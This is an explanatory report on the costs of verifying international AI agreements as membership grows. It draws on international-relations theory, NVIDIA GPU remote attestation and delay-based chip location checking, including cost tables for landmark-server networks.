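# Automated chip attestation and the cost of adding states to AI verification agreements

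## Why the number of partners matters, and what automation might change

Verification means checking whether the other parties to an international agreement are keeping it. Arms control treaties have long depended on verification, and an agreement to limit or monitor the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would too, since a state that holds back its most capable systems wants to know that its rivals are doing the same. States can use a pairwise arrangement, in which two states check each other directly, or a joint body, a standing organisation that checks on behalf of all its members or helps them to check. Which of the two costs less depends on how many states take part, and perhaps also on how much of the checking can be automated.

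Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will deploy a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time) on a large scale until tests have measured how much it would help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of this kind as an example of what states might want to verify. With two members, there is only one relationship to manage, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deals mainly with how these two countries could check each other. Now suppose other states with large data centres join, until there are thirty members. If every member checks every other, the tenth adds nine new arrangements and the thirtieth adds twenty-nine, bringing the total to 435.

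### What two states have to do, and what a joint body does instead

Each of those arrangements takes a lot of work. The two governments negotiate the rule and agree on what will count as evidence. Each declares its sites, its chips and what it uses them for, and gives the other some access to places or data. Baker and colleagues divide the checking that follows into confirming that the declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. When the two sides find a discrepancy, they have to decide whether it is a mistake or a breach.

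In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the state that demonstrates its compliance the Prover and the state that examines the evidence the Verifier, and they note that some agreements require states to take both roles. If thirty states checked one another in pairs, each would be both Prover and Verifier in twenty-nine pairings. Each added partner would also give one more foreign government a claim to access. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that current approaches to mutual verification would demand so much transparency that they could compromise national security and speed the transfer of technology between rivals.

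With a joint body, the thirtieth state to join would negotiate its entry once, make one declaration, admit one inspectorate and follow one dispute procedure. The International Monetary Fund is a mild example. It collects, evaluates and publishes its members' balance-of-payments figures so that no member has to gather them for itself. A joint body does not have to punish violators itself. In the World Trade Organization, a central panel judges whether a state has broken the rules, and the injured state carries out any retaliation.

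### The older argument: more members, more centralisation

The idea that a growing group will want such a body is an old one in international relations. The two natural sources for it make different claims.

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane argues that self-interested governments set up regimes to reduce transaction costs, which are the costs of finding things out, striking bargains and holding people to them. By regimes he means shared principles, norms, rules and procedures, with or without an organisation attached. He argues that once a regime exists, the marginal cost of dealing with each additional issue is lower than it would be without one. Demand for regimes therefore rises where issues are closely linked, because separate deals on those issues interfere with one another, a point Keohane had already made about "issue density" in a 1982 article. This argument concerns the number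 of issues, whereas a thirtieth state adds a member to an existing issue. On the number of states, Keohane observes that collective action problems are less severe in world politics than one might fear, because the states that matter are few and can watch one another closely. Readers may infer that cooperation would be harder among many states, but Keohane's economies of scale do not extend to additional members.

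Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal conjecture in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that centralisation increases with the number of members. They call an institution centralised when a single body performs some important task, even if that task is only collecting information. Their reasons are partly about cost, since one organisation can replace many bilateral negotiations, and states that coordinate their operations gain economies of scale and avoid duplicating each other's efforts.

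Koremenos and colleagues also argue that centralisation helps large groups deter cheating. In a large group, a state that cheats one partner risks only that partner's goodwill, which may not be enough to stop it. Cooperation holds up better if every other member punishes the cheat, but they must all know what happened, and communication among them all takes a lot of effort. Koremenos and colleagues draw on Randall Calvert, who showed that a "director" acting as a clearing house for information can keep members informed with less effort. The International Coffee Organization played this part by pooling importing countries' reports on what the exporters had shipped. Large groups can in theory cooperate without a centre, but even a little uncertainty about who did what makes such cooperation tenuous, and Koremenos and colleagues count uncertainty about behaviour as a separate reason to centralise.

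These conjectures hold everything else equal. Koremenos and colleagues note that states also worry that an international agency will waste money and, worse, expand its own authority, so centralisation may stay low overall however many states take part. Kenneth Oye had argued that states can avoid the problem of large numbers by splitting dealings among many states into simple bilateral ones. Koremenos and colleagues agree for some issues but not for others, notably those where success requires everyone to act together.

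### Why chips, and what a signed report proves

The case for automation starts from advanced AI's need for a great deal of hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for checking hardware: frontier AI cannot do without computing power, large installations are hard to hide, their capacity is measurable, suppliers can withhold chips (whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy), and the supply is concentrated. A single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. If a handful of chip designers built a reporting function into their products, it would in time reach most of the sites that matter.

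The hardware may become harder to spot. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. Verification would then have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

A chip could give a distant rival evidence that the rival doesn't have to take on trust. Keohane cites Thomas Schelling's 1960 remark about surprise attack that a state under suspicion cannot clear itself merely by telling the truth, because it also needs some way to authenticate the facts. Cryptography can now authenticate certain facts about machines, with tools that web browsers use routinely.

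A digital signature is a string of digits that a device computes from a message and a secret number. An AI chip's secret number is its device key, which stays inside that one chip. Anyone with the matching public number can confirm that the holder of the secret signed exactly this message, and changing a single character makes the signature fail. The public number does not identify the chip, so the checker also needs a certificate, which is a statement that the number belongs to this chip, signed by someone the checker already trusts. A second certificate can confirm whose key signed the first, and so on up a chain to a root key, which the chip's maker normally holds.

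Remote attestation combines these tools. The chip takes a measurement, or fingerprint, of its firmware (the built-in software that controls it), signs the measurement with its device key and sends it to the verifier, the party that requested the report. The verifier compares the measurement with reference values, which are the published fingerprints of approved firmware. If everything matches, the verifier has good evidence that a genuine chip of a known make is running approved software, even if the chip is in a rival's data centre overseas. The signature shows who signed the report and that nobody has altered it since, but whether the report is true depends on how well and how honestly the chip was designed.

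### The argument from cheap reports

Someone who thinks that attestation changes the arithmetic of membership could argue as follows.

1. AI chips can report their own identity, state and location.
2. Anyone can check such a report at almost no cost.
3. Each additional pairwise arrangement is therefore cheap.
4. A growing agreement therefore need not create a joint body.

No author appears to have made the whole argument, so readers have to assemble it from the work of people with different aims.

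The ability of chips to report on themselves is partly established and partly predicted. Baker and colleagues say that some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips, and they expect reporting from inside the chip to give the fullest view of what the chip is doing. But it is only one of their six layers of verification, and they say it faces unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including untrusted suppliers. The experts behind the UN brief disagree about whether hardware mechanisms could work between rival states at all. The optimists think producing them at scale would take about two years, while the pessimists think it is impossible.

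Harack and colleagues argue that checking can be cheap by pointing to the internet, which already runs on global verification systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that hardware mechanisms do not depend on an auditor's capacity to oversee AI uses that will grow larger and more numerous. Harack and colleagues come closest to addressing the cost of another partner when they say that a Prover could build a single system and use it to show compliance with global rules, the rules of smaller groups, regional law and domestic law. Their example adds sets of rules rather than partners, but the saving should carry over, since the Prover installs the equipment once and a thirtieth Verifier can read what the second one reads. However, their design also runs the detailed compliance tests in a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected. They would allow several such centres in different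 jurisdictions, but somebody has to build, guard and staff each one, and thirty states that share a centre are already partway to forming a joint body.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closest to this conclusion. It discusses a proposed secure processor, here called a guarantee processor, that sits beside an AI chip, makes verifiable claims about the chip and can enforce agreed rules. In one version of the scheme, a group of states, ideally all those able to make AI chips, fit the mechanism to a significant fraction of their data-centre chips and use it to verify one another. The hardware enforces nothing in this version, and states that catch a violator retaliate through other channels. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* presents the same mechanism as something that could "act as a trusted third party" between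 states, a role that might otherwise go to an international inspectorate. This has an appeal beyond saving money, because states are wary of central bodies and it may be hard to find an inspector whom all the rivals trust. However, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also builds on guarantee processors and advocates a global regime, so the technology is compatible with either arrangement.

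Keohane offers the best theoretical support for the idea that states need no institution if pairwise arrangements cost little. He remarks that if regimes cost nothing to build, there would be little point in building them, because agreements would also cost nothing and governments could make one whenever a problem arose. But the costs he has in mind include those of bargaining, which a signed report doesn't reduce. The thirtieth state must still agree with twenty-nine others on what the rule is, which firmware counts as approved and what happens after a failed check. Keohane also warns that if bargaining among more than two parties costs almost nothing, any coalition may break up in favour of a better one, and the renegotiation may never end.

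Attestation addresses some of the reasons Koremenos and colleagues give for centralising better than others. It directly addresses the duplication of checking. It might also replace part of the clearing house, because a state outside the original exchange can examine the same signed report. If reports reduce uncertainty about behaviour, they also weaken a motive for centralising that is unrelated to cost, which supports the argument in a way its own premises don't include. Attestation helps much less with interpretation. A central body can help states judge whether a lapse was deliberate or excusable. Harack and colleagues observe that AI chips often develop faults, so a missing report may mean that a chip is broken or that it has been concealed, and signatures cannot distinguish the two.

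Punishment may be the hardest part to conduct in pairs. Restraint in developing dangerous AI seems to be one of the issues that Oye's method does not fit, because each state's restraint or recklessness affects everyone's safety. Koremenos and colleagues cite George Downs and David Rocke's point that when one state violates a three-state treaty, the other two have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* envisages a similar response, in which states would probably stop verifying and complying themselves, making everyone less safe. With cheap reports, twenty-nine members could learn promptly that a thirtieth had cheated, but each would still have to decide whether to resume a race that also threatens the twenty-eight others who had complied.

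## How a chip proves its identity and state to a distant verifier

Remote attestation is already a commercial product. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, developed it for customers who run confidential work on computers they don't own, such as a hospital that analyses patient records in a rented data centre. Before the hospital sends its data, it wants evidence that the machine contains a genuine chip with unaltered firmware. A government checking a rival's data centre would want the same evidence. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the feature for three generations of data-centre chips: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin.

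### One attestation from start to finish

The process starts at manufacture. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA fuses a unique device key into every GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI computing) and issues a certificate for that key under the company's root key.

When the GPU starts up, permanent code inside it loads the firmware and checks its signature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), states that the GPU will run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU then derives an attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of the firmware, and certifies that key with the device key. The attestation key, rather than the device key, signs the reports. A GPU that starts with different measured firmware therefore has a different attestation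 key.

A verifier first collects the chain of five certificates, which cover the attestation key, the device key, the authority that provisioned the device, the chip model and the root key. The verifier replaces the root certificate supplied by the machine under test with its own copy, because a tampered machine could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. It then checks the signatures up to the root and asks NVIDIA whether any of the certificates has been revoked. The maker revokes a certificate when it no longer vouches for the key, for example after a theft.

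The verifier then sends a challenge, a newly generated random string. NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3*, the manual for its online checking service, specifies 64 hexadecimal characters, too many to guess. The GPU puts the string into its report and signs the full report. A data centre therefore can't save a good report, change the firmware and resend the old report, because it would contain the wrong string.

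The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the fingerprint of a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also lists the versions of the GPU's start-up firmware and its driver, the software that the rest of the computer uses to control it. The verifier uses these version numbers to fetch two files of reference values from NVIDIA, confirms that NVIDIA signed them, and compares the reference values with the fingerprints in the report. If any fingerprint doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state.

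The verdict summarizes many smaller results. In NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, these include whether the challenge matched, whether each certificate was current, whether the measurements agreed with the reference values, whether the GPU requires signed firmware at start-up, and whether its debugging facilities are switched on.

The GPU doesn't communicate with the outside world directly, so software on the computer's main processor (the CPU) has to collect the report and pass it on. In the procedure above, the verifier is a program in a protected area of that same computer, and a foreign government would also want proof that this program is genuine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the usual solution, in which the remote party checks a signed report from the Intel CPU together with the one from the NVIDIA GPU. A government could instead receive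 the raw GPU report and check it at home, but it would still need the CPU's report to learn which software was using the GPU. Verifying even a single server may therefore require trusting two suppliers' root keys.

### Which steps depend on the chipmaker

A verifier can choose the challenge, check the signatures and compare the measurements on its own computer. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* lists the software for this among the client-side components. NVIDIA also runs three online services. One distributes reference values, one reports whether certificates have been revoked, and the third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, performs the whole check and returns a signed result.

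A verifier can easily replace NVIDIA's remote checking service with a local program, but the services that supply reference values and revocation status are harder to do without. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* recommends local checking for networks with no internet connection, yet the local program in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* still calls NVIDIA for both. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a system that stores this data on the customer's premises, but customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get the system, and stored revocation data can be out of date.

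Using another company's verification service doesn't necessarily remove the dependence on NVIDIA. Intel runs a service that checks the report from its own CPU and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's returns an error. If NVIDIA's reply is slow, the challenge may expire before it arrives.

NVIDIA also decides who may use its services and how heavily. It announced that after 15 August 2025 it would slow down requests from users without an account key, and the *Deployment Guide* says the keys are optional for now but will be compulsory in future. Most companies would barely notice, but a government checking a rival would be relying on a foreign firm to keep answering its queries. Whoever controls the root key has an even more basic power, because they can decide which chips count as genuine.

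### What the second, tenth and thirtieth verifiers add

In the thirty-member agreement imagined earlier, the same GPUs would have to satisfy twenty-nine foreign governments, but most of the work behind a report doesn't have to be repeated for each one. It helps to sort the costs by what makes them grow.

| Cost grows with | Main items | What the thirtieth verifier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip | Fusing the key, issuing the certificate, signing and checking reports | Nothing at manufacture, then a little computing time |
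| Each chip model or firmware release | Publishing reference values, reviewing the firmware | Nothing if it accepts an existing review, otherwise a review of its own |
| Each supplier | Root certificate, checking software, account with the supplier, trained staff | One set for each supplier |
| Each pair of states | Network access, acceptance rules, handling of failed reports | Twenty-nine sets |

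Automation helps most with per-chip costs. NVIDIA fuses a key into each chip once, however many governments rely on it. Checking a report means verifying about six signatures, five on the certificates and one on the report itself. If each takes a millisecond on one core of an ordinary processor, which is a cautious estimate, a government that checked ten million foreign GPUs every day would keep that core busy for about seventeen hours, and a single server has dozens of cores. Each additional verifier needs one such server, which is a trivial expense for a state.

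Costs per model or release depend on how much the members trust one another's work. NVIDIA calculates the reference values once, and every verifier can download them. But a match only proves that the firmware is NVIDIA's. Someone still has to decide whether each version does what the agreement requires. A thirtieth verifier adds nothing to these costs if all the members accept one review, but if none of them trusts the others' reviewers, each release will need thirty reviews.

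The checking software needs maintenance too. *GPU Claims* documents three versions of the results format, with different fields, and its test of the chip's architecture still names only Ampere (an older generation) and Hopper, although NVIDIA sells attestation for Blackwell and Rubin. An engineer at a company can allow for such a discrepancy, but if a treaty made a foreign state's compliance depend on the same test, somebody would need the authority to correct it.

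Each verifier also has to learn a supplier's system, install the software, obtain an authentic copy of the root certificate and arrange access to the reference values. It does this once per supplier, however many states use that supplier's chips. Adding the tenth member therefore takes roughly as much work as adding the second, and the total work grows with the number of members rather than the number of pairs.

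The remaining costs recur with each partner. A host state has to let the challenge into its data centre and the report out, and it will want to inspect any channel that connects a rival's computer to its own. The two states also have to approve firmware and agree on how often each GPU must report, how long an outage may last and what to do about ambiguous results. For instance, if NVIDIA suspends a certificate, the verdict carries a warning, and governments might disagree about whether to accept the GPU until the matter is resolved.

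On a small scale, organisations that train a model together can already verify one another's machines, as NVFlare's *Confidential Computing* describes. Each participant applies its own security policy to the others' reports and may refuse to join if a report falls short, so only participants that accept one another work together, and they need no central judge. A participant that fails is excluded from a shared project, but between states that have agreed to restrain their AI development, refusing a report could be the first step in abandoning the agreement.

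Handling failed reports may cost more than all the other steps. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* suggests retrying or switching driver versions after some errors, and reporting persistent ones to NVIDIA. For at least one kind of failure, it recommends that users stop using the device or software and get a replacement. This is sensible advice for a customer who wants a working GPU, but a foreign verifier also needs to know whether the failure was innocent. The host state will be able to give the same explanation whether it was or not.

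If one report in ten thousand failed on a given day, a state with a million GPUs would have a hundred failures to explain. If twenty-nine partners each enquired separately about every failure, the state would have 2,900 enquiries to answer that day. The members could agree to accept a single explanation for each failure, which would bring the number back to a hundred, but someone would then have to judge those explanations on behalf of all of them.

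### One challenge for each verifier, or one report for all

Some of the pairwise overhead comes from the challenge itself. If every verifier insists on sending its own challenge, each GPU must answer twenty-nine in every round, and each data centre must keep twenty-nine channels open. The extra channels are a burden, particularly at sites that a government would prefer to keep off the network altogether, though the extra signing is not.

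Alternatively, each GPU could sign one report per round, and the host state could publish it for every member to check. The report would still need a challenge, since otherwise it might be months old, and all the verifiers would have to believe that the host state hadn't known the challenge in advance. With standard cryptography, the members can create such a challenge together. Each member picks a random number and publishes a fingerprint of it, which stops the member from changing the number later. Once all the fingerprints are published, the members reveal their numbers and combine them into a single challenge. Nobody can predict the result as long as one member has chosen honestly. The members would need a rule for anyone who refuses to reveal a number, and someone to run the procedure, which would be a small shared service.

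Verdicts from NVIDIA's own service are simpler to share. NVIDIA issues them as signed tokens in a standard format and publishes the key needed to check them, so any number of readers can use the same verdict. Those readers would be accepting NVIDIA's judgement about the GPU without repeating the comparison themselves.

Publishing reports from a whole data centre would reveal how many GPUs it has, along with their identifiers and firmware versions, which the host state may regard as a military secret. Separate challenges let the state decide what to disclose to each verifier. They also let a verifier time the reply, which it must do to estimate how far away the GPU is. For identity and firmware alone, however, one published report provides the same evidence as twenty-nine private ones and saves most of the cost of channels. Publication does not resolve disagreements over acceptance rules or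 failed reports.

### More suppliers, more schemes

So far the verifiers have only had to check one maker's GPUs and an Intel CPU. States in a real agreement would use chips from several suppliers. NVFlare has separate modules for NVIDIA GPUs, Intel CPUs, AMD CPUs and a container service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, because each platform produces its own kind of report. None of these modules covers AMD's AI accelerators, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend chips. To include these chips, a verifier would have to learn from each maker what its chips can report and build a separate check for each.

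Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers AMD's established scheme less relevant to frontier AI than NVIDIA's because it attests mainly to the CPU. Companies such as Google and Huawei, or states, may also have little reason to document their security designs for foreign governments. NVIDIA documented its design because its customers needed the information to use the product.

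The suppliers can't use one another's certificates either. Some NVIDIA equipment relies on an external security chip for attestation, and NVIDIA does not support attestation certificates from any other issuer on these chips. Engineers are trying to standardise at least the results. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, propose a common format for the combined attestation result from an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU. The proposal comes from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA staff and covers machines in Azure. If others adopted it, verifiers would save some programming, but they would still need each supplier's root certificate, reference values and revocation data.

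Agreement on common attestation standards may take a while. In the summary of a June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, listed inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in attestation policy standards among the problems they had encountered. Those problems arose among companies that want their products to work together. Rival states that design chips partly to avoid depending on each other have less incentive to cooperate.

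With four incompatible schemes, thirty verifiers would need 120 installations between them, or four if they all trusted the same software. The work created by an additional member depends on which chips it uses. A thirtieth state that uses only NVIDIA's GPUs needs its own installations but creates no new ones for the others. If it brings the first Huawei chips into the agreement, all twenty-nine existing members have to support another scheme.

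### What a valid report establishes

A valid report establishes, as NVIDIA promises, that the GPU is genuine and its firmware authentic. It also shows that the GPU signed the report after the verifier issued the challenge, and that the settings it measured were among those NVIDIA allows. A host state couldn't produce such a report by making a false declaration or installing its own firmware disguised as NVIDIA's, unless it had broken into the chip or obtained a key.

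The report doesn't give the GPU's location. It also doesn't reliably show which machine the GPU is in, because a genuine GPU elsewhere could respond in place of one that would fail attestation. Nertney and Gilson cite such relay and substitution attacks as one reason to bind the parts of a system together. NVIDIA is working on attesting whole racks of its Vera Rubin system, with dozens of GPUs, CPUs and network switches, as one unit. It is also extending attestation beyond confidential computing to uses such as monitoring large numbers of chips, which it calls fleet intelligence.

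*GPU Claims* has no entry for what the GPU is computing. The CPU's report can show which software the machine loaded at launch, but a general-purpose training program could train either a permitted model or a forbidden one. Hopper GPUs have counters for the operations they perform, which Ansari discusses as a possible basis for measuring use, but NVIDIA disables its performance counters in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing. Even a perfect set of reports from declared GPUs provides no information about undeclared ones.

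Ansari's ratings suggest that remote attestation is not yet ready for a treaty. Ansari sorts twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI into four levels of readiness: deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. Remote attestation that builds on existing commercial hardware is near-term, meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Governance grade" attestation, which would have to withstand a state with physical possession of the chips, still requires research and development, meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Physical inspection is the only verification mechanism that Ansari rates as deployable now.

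The gap exists because NVIDIA designed the commercial product to protect a customer's data from software attacks and simple physical ones. Nertney and Mandakolathur place sophisticated physical attacks outside its scope. That is reasonable when the data centre's owner is a cloud company with a reputation to protect, but in an arms control agreement the owner may be the party suspected of cheating, with a national laboratory to help it. Ansari doesn't think the hardware has to be impossible to break. The proposed standard against states is that tampering should leave traces, so someone has to inspect the hardware in person.

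The ratings are based on one author's reading of the published literature, without a survey of experts, and they leave out economic costs. Ansari's category also includes licences that a regulator must renew to keep a chip running at full speed, so a system that only reports might be easier to achieve. One of the technical objections is out of date. Ansari writes that confidential computing doesn't yet work across several GPUs, but Nertney and Mandakolathur had described eight-GPU systems for both Hopper and Blackwell in August 2025.

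Ansari's matching of mechanisms to agreements is more encouraging for the pairwise approach. Ansari lists remote attestation, location tracking and export controls among the tools for bilateral agreements. In Ansari's scheme, a multilateral treaty with its own verification body would rely mainly on physical inspection, supply-chain controls and several mechanisms that still need research, such as on-chip meters that count computations. Ansari expects that treaty layer to take at least six to eight years.

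## How a chip's location is checked, and at what cost

A signed report shows that a GPU is genuine, but the GPU will keep producing valid reports if its owner ships it to another country. States that had declared their chips site by site would want to know about such a move. Since the GPU can already answer a new challenge, a verifier can learn something about its location by timing the answer.

Developers of this method, called delay-based location verification, have so far aimed it at smuggling, particularly of American AI chips into China, where the United States restricts their sale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The available cost estimates therefore come from work on export control, and some change considerably when the method is used to verify a treaty.

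### Timing a signed reply

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives one of the fullest accounts of the method. The verifier uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. The chip signs the challenge and sends it back, and the landmark checks the signature to confirm that the reply came from that chip rather than from another computer closer by.

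No signal travels faster than light, so the elapsed time puts a ceiling on the distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip to the chip and back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. If the chip must have spent at least 2 of those milliseconds computing its signature, the limit falls to 800 km. The verifier should subtract only the shortest time the chip could have needed, because every millisecond subtracted by mistake lowers the limit by 100 km, and a chip that is too far away might then pass.

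Timing a reply to one landmark places the chip within a circle on the map, and using several landmarks narrows its location to the area where their circles overlap. IAPS puts the precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and on how many landmarks are nearby. GPS is precise to 3 to 100 metres, but a GPS receiver calculates its position from radio signals that its owner can imitate, and researchers have done so with about $200 of effort and equipment. GPS reception is also poor inside data centres. Timing a reply needs no antenna and probably no new hardware. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, NVIDIA would only have to issue a firmware update. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald said the method had already worked in a demonstration on NVIDIA's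 H100 chips.

Internet traffic is slower than light in a straight fibre. IAPS cites a message from Moscow to New York that travels 11,050 km to cover a distance of about 7,500 km. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. For the Shanghai trip, the formula gives a limit of 35,600 km, which is useless because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. A verifier can reduce the effect of congestion by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply, but it can do little about a bad route except find a landmark with a better one.

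### Tokyo, Shanghai and the speed of light

IAPS illustrates the method with signal times measured between real data centres. In its example, a Japanese company buys an export-controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the company installs the chip in Tokyo, the signal takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka and is very unlikely to be in China. Part of North Korea is also within that radius, but Brass and Aarne doubt that a North Korean connection could be so fast. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the radius to 4,848 km. A circle of that size contains all of Japan and much of China, so the measurement can't show whether the chip has left Japan, but it gives an investigator a reason to look for it.

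A chip's owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. If the rules treat a late reply as a failed test, the owner gains nothing by delaying it. A determined owner may still be able to fool methods that estimate a chip's most likely position from typical network speeds, by making the actual speeds differ from the typical ones.

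The limit of 200 km per millisecond applies only to fibre. Radio and laser signals travel through air and space at about 300 km per millisecond, and a state might be able to afford such a link. A verifier that suspects a state should therefore use the higher speed, which nothing can exceed, and accept larger circles. For the chip in Tokyo, the radius grows from 933 to about 1,400 km. The circle then includes parts of north-eastern China, so the verifier can no longer use the landmark in Osaka to rule out that the chip is in China. Brass and Aarne tried the higher speed on real network times and thought that such failures might occur in more than half of cases. The obvious remedy is to use closer landmarks. A chip that answers within one millisecond is within 150 km, whatever link its owner has built.

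Checking a chip's location would be harder for a treaty than it is for export control. The American government mainly wants to know that a chip is not in China, which landmarks in friendly countries can show. A party to an agreement would want to know that the chips China had declared at a particular site were still there, and landmarks in Japan or South Korea could place a chip in western China only within a circle thousands of kilometres across. The landmarks would have to be in China, where, IAPS warns, the state could gain physical access to them. A chip owner who controls some of the landmarks can shift the chip's apparent position by hundreds of kilometres.

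Even with well-protected landmarks, it would be hard to tell a declared data centre from a secret one across town. The landmarks could show that a large consignment of chips had not gone to another province. They might also reveal a move, since a lasting change in a chip's usual response time suggests either a new location or a new network connection. IAPS puts treaty verification in its most demanding category, where the opponent has ample resources and doesn't mind being found out. It concedes that such an opponent could sometimes defeat a delay-based check. Brass and Aarne still favour the method because it would make cheating more expensive and occasionally catch someone.

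### What the landmarks cost

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme for export control would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It expected that several dozen landmark servers at most would cover the world. Its very tentative figures were $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. At those rates, 36 servers would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years, which is consistent with the estimate of less than $1 million.

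These figures cover ordinary servers in commercial data centres. They exclude the cost of investigators and of protecting a landmark on a rival's territory from that rival. Failed location checks might need less follow-up work than failed firmware checks, because all the chips in a data centre share its connection and a slow route makes them all fail together. One enquiry or one new landmark could then resolve the failures of thousands of chips.

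*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar 2026), also published by the institute, compares delay-based checks with two alternatives that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, could introduce within about a year. Inspectors can visit a site, which works well but takes so much labour that Avellar would reserve it for high-risk exports. An auditor can instead direct someone through the building by video, which is cheaper but easier for the owner to fake, perhaps even with AI-generated footage. Delay-based checks cost relatively little and give nearly continuous information, but they show little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar suggests using them first and following up with video or inspectors when something looks wrong.

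Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached much the same conclusion in a 2026 cost-benefit analysis. According to the summary on CSET's *export controls* page, they compared the two methods they had judged best, timed signals and physical inspections, and found timed signals more cost-effective. They recommend a signal-based system supplemented by a few inspections. Their analysis is about one government enforcing export controls, so it supports the claim that the thirtieth site is cheap to check but doesn't cover what a thirtieth government would pay to check that site independently.

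### One set of landmarks or thirty

The cost of adding a verifier depends on whose landmarks each government trusts. The members can't publish one report for everyone, as they could for firmware, because someone has to time the chip's reply as it arrives. But a landmark that they all trust can time the reply once, sign the result and send it to all of them. Adding a verifier then costs little more than reading the results.

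If every government insists on its own landmarks, the number of servers rises with the number of pairs of members. Suppose an agreement has thirty members and checking a member's chips takes two landmarks on its territory. A shared network needs sixty servers. If each member instead places two of its own in each of the twenty-nine others, the total is 1,740. Groups of allies might also each run one network. The table shows the cost of these arrangements over three years, based on the server costs that IAPS gives.

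| Arrangement | Servers for thirty members | Cost over three years | Servers added by the thirtieth member | Added cost over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 60 | $0.45m to $1.35m | 2 | $15,000 to $45,000 |
| Three networks, one for each bloc | 180 | $1.35m to $4.05m | 6 | $45,000 to $135,000 |
| A separate network for each member | 1,740 | $13m to $39m | 116 | $0.87m to $2.6m |

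In the last case, the thirtieth member adds 116 servers because it has to place 58 abroad and the other members have to place 58 on its territory. These totals are only illustrative, since two landmarks would be too few for a country as large as China and more than enough for Singapore. Even the most wasteful arrangement would cost less over three years than a tenth of the $450 million that, according to Avellar, the Trump administration has requested for BIS for a single year. Governments that could afford frontier AI could afford this too. Protecting the servers would raise the cost, perhaps several times over, but it would still not be large by military standards.

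Access would be a more serious obstacle. With separate networks, each state would have to accept 58 computers belonging to 29 foreign governments, connect them to its main data centres by fast lines, and promise not to touch them. Its security service would probably regard each one as a listening post. With a shared network, each state would host only two computers, but the members would have to agree on who builds, guards and updates them, and whoever did so would be doing part of a joint body's work.

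Members could compromise by pooling landmarks run by different governments, with two or three rival operators in each large country, and letting each verifier choose which to trust. Each landmark's circle is valid independently of the others, so a verifier can ignore any landmark it distrusts and still rely on the rest, with some loss of precision. One trustworthy landmark close to a data centre is enough to set a reliable maximum distance. For most members, the cost of pooling would be close to that of a shared network, although a state with no trusted operator near the sites it cares about would still have to negotiate for a landmark of its own.

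### Sites with no outside connection

These checks work only if the chip can respond. If it doesn't, the verifier knows only that no reply came. A chip can't respond while it is packed in a crate or switched off by its owner, or if its data centre is air-gapped, meaning kept off every outside network. Some operators air-gap sensitive data centres, and military sites are obvious candidates.

For export control, the usual solution is to send an auditor to the site. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for a location-checking law in the United States, points to periodic on-site audits as the option for air-gapped data centres. The auditor could read the chips' serial numbers in person, so bringing a portable landmark and timing the chips from inside the building would add little, even though it would place them within a very small circle.

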